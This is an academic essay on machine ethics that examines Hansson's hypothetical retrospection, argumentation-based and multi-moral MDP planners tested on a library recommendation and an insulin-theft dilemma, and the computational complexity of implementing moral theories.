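Della Foresta (2020) argues that consequentialism is still the most plausible basis for a machine ethic, and discusses moral conflict in connection with deontology. This is a fair challenge to critics of consequentialism, because a machine whose duties conflict needs a way to choose between them.

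Hansson's most distinctive objection is that expected utility is unstable, because the calculation looks much less satisfactory once the harm has happened. Hansson infers this from how companies respond to fatal accidents. They hardly ever say that the deaths were an acceptable part of a policy that maximised total utility, and instead either admit that they should have done more or blame somebody else. However, companies have legal and commercial reasons not to defend such deaths in public, whatever their managers believe. A bad result also doesn't show that the decision was wrong, and Hansson's own procedure depends on that point.

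Hansson accepts expected utility in some cases. Suppose a country expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the aim is to reduce deaths, these figures are a strong argument for making seat belts compulsory, because random effects even out over so many accidents. He denies that the same argument works for unique or very rare events.

### Why rules cannot forbid every risk

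As Kolker and colleagues report, Hansson shows that a rule-based theory would be far too strict if it tried to avoid these problems by forbidding any action that might break a rule. A care robot that must never risk causing a death could not hand its patient a glass of water, because he might choke.

The usual remedy is a threshold, so that an action is wrong only if the probability of a violation exceeds some limit. There is no agreed limit. Raising it when an action has large benefits starts to turn the theory into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which its supporters wanted to avoid. But a fixed limit of 1 per cent, for example, would allow a robot to take a hundred separate risks of 0.5 per cent, which together give a 39 per cent chance of at least one violation.

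### Looking back from every outcome

Hansson starts from everyday advice: "Do not do that. You will regret it." But regret is a poor guide, because people also regret things they could not have known. Someone who declines to invest in a risky company may regret it when the shares soar, and still think the decision was right. Hansson therefore sets conditions on how one looks back:

- The judgement uses only the information available when the decision was made.
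- It uses the moral values that the person holds now, even if they expect to change them.
- It covers the whole course of events up to the point of looking back, as well as the final state.

A person looking back from one possible future can defend a decision by appealing to the others, as one of his examples shows. A factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If the alarm never goes off, the owner can still defend buying it because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not having bought sprinklers, but can reply that a fire was improbable and that the cost of sprinklers would have ruled out other investments.

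Since nobody can examine every branch, Hansson suggests looking for the one in which each option would be hardest to defend. If no option is acceptable from every viewpoint, the person faces a kind of moral dilemma and should pick the option whose worst violation is mildest. With f(a, v) for the degree to which option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*, the rule is to minimise

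max_v f(a, v)

This is less cautious than it looks, because *f* already accounts for the probabilities known at the time. A failure that was very unlikely may count as only a small violation, or none.

The procedure can also take into account who bears a risk. Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though strong enough reasons can override this right. In a standard risk-benefit analysis, by contrast, one person's gain cancels another's loss. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, a pedestrian who also drives may accept the danger from other people's cars because those people accept the danger from hers.

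Hypothetical retrospection uses the same knowledge and values as thinking directly about the options, but Hansson argues that imagining oneself after the event makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, which can change its result. This is plausible for a manager who has to picture explaining an accident to the victims' families, but not for a program, which calculates in the same way whatever viewpoint its designer has in mind. Kolker and colleagues give a different reason for using the procedure in machines, which is that it provides a way to choose an action and justify the choice.

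### Arguments that attack one another

Their program starts with a list of actions and the branches that might follow each one, with probabilities. For every branch it generates an argument that the action was acceptable, even though it led to this result. An argument from branch b₁ of action a₁ attacks an argument from branch b₂ of action a₂ if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

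1. Did b₂ violate a moral principle that b₁ did not?
2. Did a₂ have a greater probability of violating that principle than a₁?

The first question identifies a reason for complaint, and the second allows the foresight defence. Someone who broke a rule through bad luck can answer that the alternative was at least as likely to break it. For utilitarianism, the first question is whether b₁ had more utility than b₂, and the second is whether a₁ had more expected utility than a₂.

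An action's acceptability is the total probability of the branches whose arguments survive, and the program picks the action with the highest acceptability. This differs from Hansson's rule for dilemmas. In an invented example, one option ends in a mild violation with probability 0.6, another ends in a grave violation with probability 0.05, and only the arguments from these branches fail. The program picks the second option, because its acceptability is 0.95 and the first option's is 0.4. Hansson's rule favours the first if the grave violation still counts as worse after allowing for its low probability.

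The program does avoid the excessive strictness of a ban on all risk. If the patient has a one-in-a-million chance of choking, giving him water loses only one millionth of its acceptability, while leaving him thirsty loses nearly all of its acceptability because almost every branch is objectionable under the utilitarian theory.

### The library recommendation

Kolker and colleagues test the program on an automated university library. A student logs in the night before a test. All the other students have borrowed the same book, so it is probably useful. But recommending it would use their borrowing data without permission, and they might think it unfair if they found out.

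If the library recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6. The student passes with probability 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so the overall chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. There is a 0.05 chance that the others find out. If the library ignores the book, the chance of passing is 0.30. Passing has a utility of 1. The table applies the two questions to four versions of the case:

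| What counts | Expected utility: recommend, ignore | Acceptability: recommend, ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing only | 0.54, 0.30 | 1, 0.30 | Recommend |
| Discovery costs 1 | 0.49, 0.30 | 1, 0.30 | Recommend |
| Discovery costs 5 | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.51, 1 | Ignore |
| Passing, with misuse of data forbidden | 0.54, 0.30 | 0, 0.30 | Ignore |

In the first row, the only argument to fail is the one from the branch where the library ignores the book and the student fails the test, which has a probability of 0.7. (Kolker and colleagues print 0.3 in one place, but their other figures require 0.7.) Recommending the book could have led to a pass and was more likely to, so the answer to both questions is yes. When a student fails after a recommendation, the recommendation is still defensible because ignoring the book would have given a lower chance of passing.

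The choice changes when discovery lowers utility by more than 4.8, which is also where the expected utilities cross. With a single utilitarian theory on a single scale, every attack on the action with the highest expected utility fails on the second question, so that action's acceptability is 1. Any other action has at least one branch that is worse than some branch of the best action, because otherwise its average could not be lower. Its acceptability is therefore below 1. Apart from exact ties, the program always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and it needs the same numbers as an expected utility calculation.

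The result changes in the last row, where the designer adds a rule to the utilitarian theory. The rule defines a "forbidden state", a condition that no benefit is supposed to outweigh. Kolker and colleagues suggest two grounds for it: data protection law restricts the use of personal data to specified purposes, and the doctrine of double effect forbids misusing data as a means to the student's success. Recommending the book is certain to violate the rule, so every argument for recommending it fails. Ignoring the book keeps the 0.30 from the branch where the student passes anyway, so that option is chosen.

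The size of the benefit makes no difference here. Suppose the library held medical records instead, and using them without permission would raise a patient's chance of survival from 0.3 to 1. Respecting the rule would still win by 0.30 to 0. A strict deontologist might accept this, but it is an odd result for a procedure that is meant to take both theories into account.

The program clearly adds an explanation that resembles an ordinary dispute. One side argues that the library should have ignored the book because then nobody would have discovered a misuse of data. The other replies that ignoring it would have made failure more likely, and that it would make the same choice again. Few students would find a list of expected utilities as easy to challenge, even though it contains the same information.

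The program also accepts verbal estimates of probability, using the ranges that Sherman Kent proposed for intelligence reports. "Probable" means 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" means 7 per cent, give or take 5. This is more honest than inventing exact figures, but it can leave the second question unanswered. If discovery costs 5 and its probability is anywhere from 2 to 12 per cent, recommending has an expected utility between 0.44 and −0.06, while ignoring the book has an expected utility of 0.30, so either action could be better. Kolker and colleagues do not explain how the program should decide such cases.

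### Utility classes

Kolker and colleagues handle outcomes that have no common scale by sorting utilities into ranked classes. Any positive utility in a higher class ranks above all utilities in lower classes, and any negative one ranks below them. In the choice between the apple and the coin, the holiday belongs to the higher class and the apple to the lower. An agent that loses the toss gets nothing, but it can defend its choice because the coin had the greater expected utility in the higher class. An agent that took the apple has no such defence when it considers the holiday it might have won. The program therefore tosses the coin, without needing an exchange rate between apples and holidays.

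The main limit Kolker and colleagues admit is that the higher class takes priority however improbable its outcomes are. If the alternative to the coin is a free apple every day for life, the program still gives up the apples for a one-in-a-billion chance of winning the holiday. In the library, if discovery belongs to the higher class, the system will withhold the book even when the chance of discovery is one in a million and the book would guarantee a pass. Kolker and colleagues concede that sacrificing so much for a remote chance is much harder to justify, and that "expected utility clearly has a part to play".

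Utility classes, like absolute prohibitions, break the continuity axiom. If the designer uses several classes, a negligible chance of an outcome in the top class can decide the choice, whatever is at stake in the lower classes. Using a single class avoids this but requires the common scale that Hansson objected to. Utility classes are easiest to defend when the designer can leave negligible probabilities out of the model, but that requires a threshold, which has the problems described above.

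Kolker and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Combining incompatible theories may produce the disadvantages of both. The program does not represent uncertainty about the utilities themselves, which may depend on facts such as a student's finances. It also has no planner to work out what might follow each action, so it needs the branches as input.

### Several theories and a sequence of choices

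*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* adds the planner. Its Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, a starting state and a fixed number of steps. It replaces the reward with a set of moral theories, each with its own kind of information. A utilitarian theory uses numbers, which are averaged. An absolute ban on stealing uses only "yes" or "no", and a policy gets a "yes" if there is any chance that it leads to theft.

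The planner compares whole policies. Each complete history *h* that a policy might produce supplies an argument for that policy, and arguments attack one another through the same two questions. A policy's non-acceptability is

N(π) = Σₕ P(h) × n(h)

where n(h) is the number of theories with a successful objection to that history. The planner chooses a policy with the lowest total. It therefore always finds a least bad policy, whereas the system of Svegliato and colleagues may report that no policy is permissible.

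Designers can also rank the theories, with ties allowed. If a policy is better than the alternative under a higher-ranked theory, a lower-ranked theory cannot support an attack on it. Theories of equal rank can all support attacks, and these attacks add up.

The running example is an old ethical dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house. In a simplified version, he can wait two hours for a delivery, with a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, or steal Carla's insulin at once. If he steals it, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death has a utility of −10, so the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

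If a utilitarian theory and the ban on stealing have equal rank, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because it is open to a utilitarian objection whenever Hal dies. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1, because it violates the ban whatever the outcome. Hal should therefore wait, although this means 0.84 expected deaths instead of 0.5. If the utilitarian theory ranks higher, he should steal.

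### Goals, budgets and the search

The paper's second model, the Multi-Moral Stochastic Shortest Path Problem, accounts for a machine's ordinary work by adding goal states, a cost for every step and a budget. The planner discards policies whose expected cost exceeds the budget. Of the remaining policies, it keeps those with the lowest non-acceptability, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

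The budget stops the machine from doing good forever and never finishing its task. Without it, a program that manages a company's investments might give to charity until the company was bankrupt. The program's policy can depend on the time as well as the state, so it can donate for a while and then return to investing. The planner does not consider policies that choose at random, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The constraint methods described earlier sometimes need random policies.

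To find good candidates, the planner adapts AO*, a search algorithm that explores only the promising parts of a problem. It works as follows:

1. Start from the initial state, with a rough estimate of how well each theory's aims can still be met.
2. Expand the states that a promising policy could reach next.
3. Pass the results back to earlier states, keeping a separate value for each theory and for the cost.
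4. Discard any plan that goes over budget, or that another plan matches on every value and beats on at least one.
5. Repeat until the values settle and no promising state remains unexplored.

Only then does the planner list the histories of the remaining policies and compare their arguments.

### Whether Hal should steal the insulin

The experiments use a larger version of the dilemma. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. There is a 0.2 chance that the police arrest him on the way to Carla's house. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step without her insulin. Hal can leave her money, and a large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

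| Theories | Chosen policy | Expected utility: Hal, Carla | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | −8.93, −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Hal ranked first | Steal | −8.93, −1.10 | 0 |
| Carla ranked first | Wait at home | −10.21, 0 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing | Steal | −8.93, −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the large sum | −8.93, −1.10 | 0.147 |

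The 0.109 in the first row seems to come from Carla's risk of dying, which is about 0.11, because it disappears when Hal's theory ranks first and blocks attacks from hers. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* suggests instead that it arises because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. That cannot be right, because stealing is already the best policy for Hal, so his theory cannot attack it.

The other figures fit the same reading. Hal has a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128 chance of surviving two steps and avoiding arrest, and the ban adds exactly 0.128 to the non-acceptability. If the ban allows theft with compensation, it objects only when the money falls short, which adds 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038. (The published table ranks Carla's theory lower in that run, but the arithmetic fits equal ranks.)

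According to the paper, stealing matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. Hal is almost certain to die if he waits, but stealing raises his chance of survival by only about 13 percentage points and gives Carla an 11 per cent risk of death. The two policies are nearly equal in expected deaths, yet the procedure makes the choice look easy because waiting has a non-acceptability of almost 1. Every outcome in which Hal dies is objectionable under Hal's theory, including the many in which he would have died anyway on the way to Carla's house. If the theft put a second neighbour at the same risk as Carla, it would cause about 0.22 expected deaths to prevent 0.13, but its non-acceptability would be at most about 0.22, so the planner would still recommend it.

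The runs with a budget show a problem with absolute bans. In these runs, the goal is for Hal to get the insulin, and his own welfare is not among the moral theories. The planner finds a compromise that is as good for Carla as the budget allows, with an expected utility of −0.77 for her. Adding the ban on stealing leaves the non-acceptability at zero, although the chosen policy may involve theft. This is because every policy within the budget has some chance of theft, and a theory whose only values are "yes" and "no" cannot rank a smaller chance above a larger one.

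*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* acknowledges that it has tested only simple theories, limited to expected utility and absolute prohibitions. The planner evaluates each history only from its end point, whereas Hansson wanted people to consider the viewpoints along the way. Because the number of histories can grow exponentially, the paper recommends the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

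## How hard the calculations are

The planner that decides whether Hal should steal insulin has to list every history its candidate policies might produce, and each further step can multiply the number of histories. In 2005 Cloos faced the more general objection that no computer could calculate all the consequences of every action. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has exact results for Bayesian networks and Markov models.

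*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) introduces the subject with a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, may taste awful together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to rate every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to rate at one per second. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (The paper's figure of 37 billion years is an error.) A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more ingredients in the same time. Judging each ingredient on its own is quick, but may produce a bad salad.

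### What the classes mean

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's size, such as n³. Complexity classes group yes-or-no questions by difficulty, so researchers state planning problems as yes-or-no questions. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states the question for an MDP as whether some policy has a total reward of at least a target K over a given number of time steps.

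- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. A P-complete problem is among the hardest of these, and sharing the work among many processors probably won't speed it up much.
- NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it.
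- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and probably harder than anything in NP.
- An undecidable problem has no method that always gives the right answer in the end, even with unlimited time and memory.

These classes describe worst cases. If a problem is NP-hard, every exact method is probably very slow on some large inputs, but a particular robot's network may not be one of them.

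### Results for each model

A Bayesian network with twenty yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, but if no variable has more than three parents, the tables need at most 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities. Calculating with the network can still be slow. The most direct way to find the probability that one variable is true is to add up the probabilities of all 524,288 joint states in which that variable is true. In a chain, where each variable's only parent is the one before it, working through the variables in order takes only about 20 × 2² = 80 steps. Networks with many interlocking paths may have no such shortcut. As Stenseke reports, Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

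MDPs are much easier if the model lists every state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding the best policy is P-complete, whether the process runs for a fixed number of steps or forever. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), one round of calculation for a finite horizon takes on the order of |S|² × |A| steps, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million steps. With discounting, giving more weight to the distant future makes planning slower, because the limit on the number of rounds grows with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This value is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

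The calculations become hard again when a few variables describe the states. With twenty yes-or-no variables and 10 actions, one round could take 11 trillion steps, and each further variable quadruples the figure. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that, with such compact descriptions, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is complete for exponential time, a class that is known to contain problems outside P. If the plan's length can grow only polynomially, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, found that the problems range from ones that many processors can share easily to ones that need exponential memory, depending on the type of policy and how the model represents the process.

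Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning for finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, even when the model lists every state. With 3 actions and 4 observations, each step has 12 possible action-observation pairs, so ten steps produce 12¹⁰ histories, about 62 billion. A policy has to choose one of the three actions after every possible sequence of observations. There are 349,525 such sequences over the ten decisions, so the number of possible policies has more than 166,000 digits. Good methods do not list every policy, but none avoids this growth in every case.

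Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that finding the best policy is undecidable for POMDPs that run forever. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports that even approximately maximising discounted reward is undecidable, but this cannot be right if the reward for each step is bounded. Suppose the care robot's rewards lie between −100 and 0, and γ is 0.9. Rewards after step T can then change the total by at most 0.9ᵀ × 1,000 units, which is less than 1 when T is 66. A planner that ignored everything after step 66 would therefore lose less than 1 unit and have a finite problem to solve, though listing all 12⁶⁶ histories would be infeasible.

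Using simpler policies only partly reduces the difficulty. Deciding whether policies with little memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is still NP-complete, according to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024).

### What each moral theory asks a machine to calculate

Stenseke treats moral theories as sources of computational problems, each with an input and a required output. He mostly considers exact solutions, because the second-best action does not satisfy a theory that requires the best one, and an approximation would need its own moral justification.

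For consequentialism, he first imagines an oracle that states the value of any plan. With ten actions, choosing the best one takes ten questions. If the machine may combine actions, there are 1,023 combinations to ask about, and if order matters, there are 9,864,100 plans. This assumes that any combination might have any value. If the ten actions fell into two groups of five that did not affect each other, and order did not matter, 62 questions would be enough.

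Stenseke then removes the oracle, so the machine must predict consequences itself. His "Bayesian trolley problem" has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the railway's operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls the lever. The machine might have to find the probability that the trolley hits five people, or the most probable explanation of what it has observed. Both tasks are easy with 256 joint states, but for larger Bayesian networks they are NP-hard in general. If the machine must also act repeatedly without seeing everything, the problem becomes a POMDP.

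Deontology seems to need less computation, since a machine can apply a stored rule almost instantly once it recognises the situation. A simple version of the Golden Rule, which checks *n* actions against *p* preferences of each of *o* other people, takes about n × p × o steps, but the machine needs information about those preferences. Finding rules that give everyone the greatest joint benefit, and that nobody would gain by breaking if everyone else kept them, is by contrast NP-hard.

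For virtue ethics, Stenseke studies how a machine could learn good conduct from examples. If one of a finite set of |H| candidate rules is correct, the number of examples that suffices is

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ)

ε is the error rate the designer will accept, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Suppose the care robot learns when to wake patients from ten yes-or-no facts, with ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01. The robot needs about 14,300 examples if any rule is possible, but only 369 if the designer narrows the candidates to a million rules. Finding a rule that fits the examples can still be NP-hard. Stenseke also stresses that narrowing the candidates is a moral assumption that needs its own justification.

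### Judging a plan that already exists

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, study an easier task, in which the machine already has a plan and only has to judge it. Their model contains no probabilities, so all the difficulty comes from the moral principles:

| Principle | What the machine must check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in the plan is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
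| Do no harm | Skipping some of the actions would not have avoided a harm | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | No harm helps to bring about the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The previous condition and several easier ones | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid a harm | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan leads to a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

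For a co-NP problem, a computer can check a proof of "no" in polynomial time. To object to a plan under "do no harm", someone need only point out which actions the machine should have skipped. Finding those actions is harder, because a plan with twenty actions has over a million subsets. Testing one action at a time is not enough. For example, if a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle, removing either action leaves the room bright. Only removing both shows that the light was a means to seeing something.

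The deontological check is fast because the designer has already labelled every action as good, bad or neutral, so the table does not show that deontology is the simpler theory overall. In the model of a man pushed off a footbridge to stop a trolley, for example, pushing has a value of −1 from the start. The utilitarian check is hard because it requires showing that no other plan does better. Adding up the utility of a plan's final state is easy, and the double effect test includes this step to make sure that the total is positive.

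### Whether optimal moral machines are impossible

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Given the usual assumptions about complexity, this is right if a perfect machine must find the best action without unreasonable delay in every situation that could arise under a theory. Maximising expected utility, the procedure Cloos chose, is one of the hard calculations. But a designer who wants a robot for one ward does not need a method that works for every possible network, and Stenseke recommends aiming for the best result possible with limited resources.

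Exact calculations can remain fast in large networks if the domain is restricted so that only a few variables have to be considered together. Another method approximates probabilities in polynomial time if the network contains no conditional probabilities close to zero. This condition is hard to meet in machine ethics, because the worst harms are often very improbable. A designer can also remove arrows until the network is easy to solve, but if this removes a real dependence, such as ten sensors sharing a power supply, the robot will calculate the wrong answer even if the solver works as guaranteed.

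Approximate solvers come with different kinds of guarantee. For an MDP, value iteration can guarantee a policy whose value is within a fixed distance of the best. If no state's value changes by more than *d* in the last round, the policy loses at most 2γd / (1 − γ), which is 0.18 units when γ is 0.9 and *d* is 0.01. Other methods guarantee a proportion of the best value, such as 90 per cent. A proportional guarantee means little for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because their zero point is arbitrary. If utilities run from 0 to 100, adding 1,000 to all of them changes no preference, but every option then reaches 90 per cent of the best. For sampling methods, such as the Utilibot's particle filter, the guarantee is only that the error will probably be small.

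For POMDPs, even these guarantees are hard to obtain. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that for several kinds of POMDP, efficient methods are unlikely to guarantee results close to the best in every case. Stenseke describes a related problem in which a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and any child left alone may get into mischief. In general, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best possible reward in such a problem differs from zero, which rules out an efficient method that guarantees a fixed proportion of that reward. These results also describe worst cases. For a particular problem, some POMDP solvers calculate upper and lower bounds on the best value, and can stop once the gap is small enough.

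### Small errors in expected utility

A policy with close to the best expected utility may still be seriously wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a death has a utility of −1,000 and that two policies are identical except that one adds a needless 1-in-20,000 risk of killing the patient. That policy would kill about 50 people in a million uses, but its expected utility is only 0.05 lower, so a solver guaranteed to come within 0.1 of the best expected utility may return either policy.

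The designer can ask for more accuracy. An error limit of 0.001 units would allow at most one such death in a million uses. In an MDP with γ at 0.9, cutting the error to a hundredth of its size takes about 44 more rounds of value iteration, which is practical if the number of states is modest. In the POMDP with 3 actions and 4 observations, planning one step further ahead multiplies the number of histories by 12.

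Sampling can miss a rare harm. If a condition has a probability of 1 in 5,000, a particle filter with 1,000 independent particles has an 82 per cent chance of containing none that represents it. The robot then treats the condition as impossible. Its estimate of the probability is wrong by only 0.0002, but that error matters if overlooking the condition leads to a death.

Calculating expected utility more accurately does not help when it leaves out what makes an action wrong. Richens and colleagues' two treatments had equal expected utility, although only one did harm. A policy that nearly satisfies a ban on deception still deceives someone. To address this, designers can calculate the probability of each grave violation separately for the finished policy, which takes polynomial time in an MDP whose states are listed explicitly. They can also build limits on such violations into the planning,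 as Svegliato and colleagues did.

### The moral tractability thesis

Stenseke proposes that moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought are limited by what an agent can feasibly compute, a claim he calls the moral tractability thesis. The thesis counts against any psychological theory on which people solve intractable problems whenever they make a moral judgement. It also implies that an ethical theory meant to guide action should set problems its followers can solve. Stenseke also suggests using the thesis to judge responsibility, by asking whether an agent that acted badly had the time, memory and knowledge to do better.

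The ethical claim is plausible when applied to blame, since it seems unfair to blame someone for failing to do a calculation that nobody could finish. But it does not show that an intractable theory is false, because utilitarianism could still be the criterion of right action, as Cloos held.

Replacing "best" with "good enough" also may not help much. The results for Markov models are already about the yes-or-no question of whether a policy worth at least K exists, so finding a good enough policy can be as hard as finding the best. A robot can always meet a standard that depends on effort, such as choosing the best plan it can find in two seconds, but a robot with a slower processor would then have a lower moral standard to meet. Unlike a person, who cannot choose the brain they reason with, a hospital can choose a faster computer, give the robot a narrower job or leave the decision to a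 nurse.
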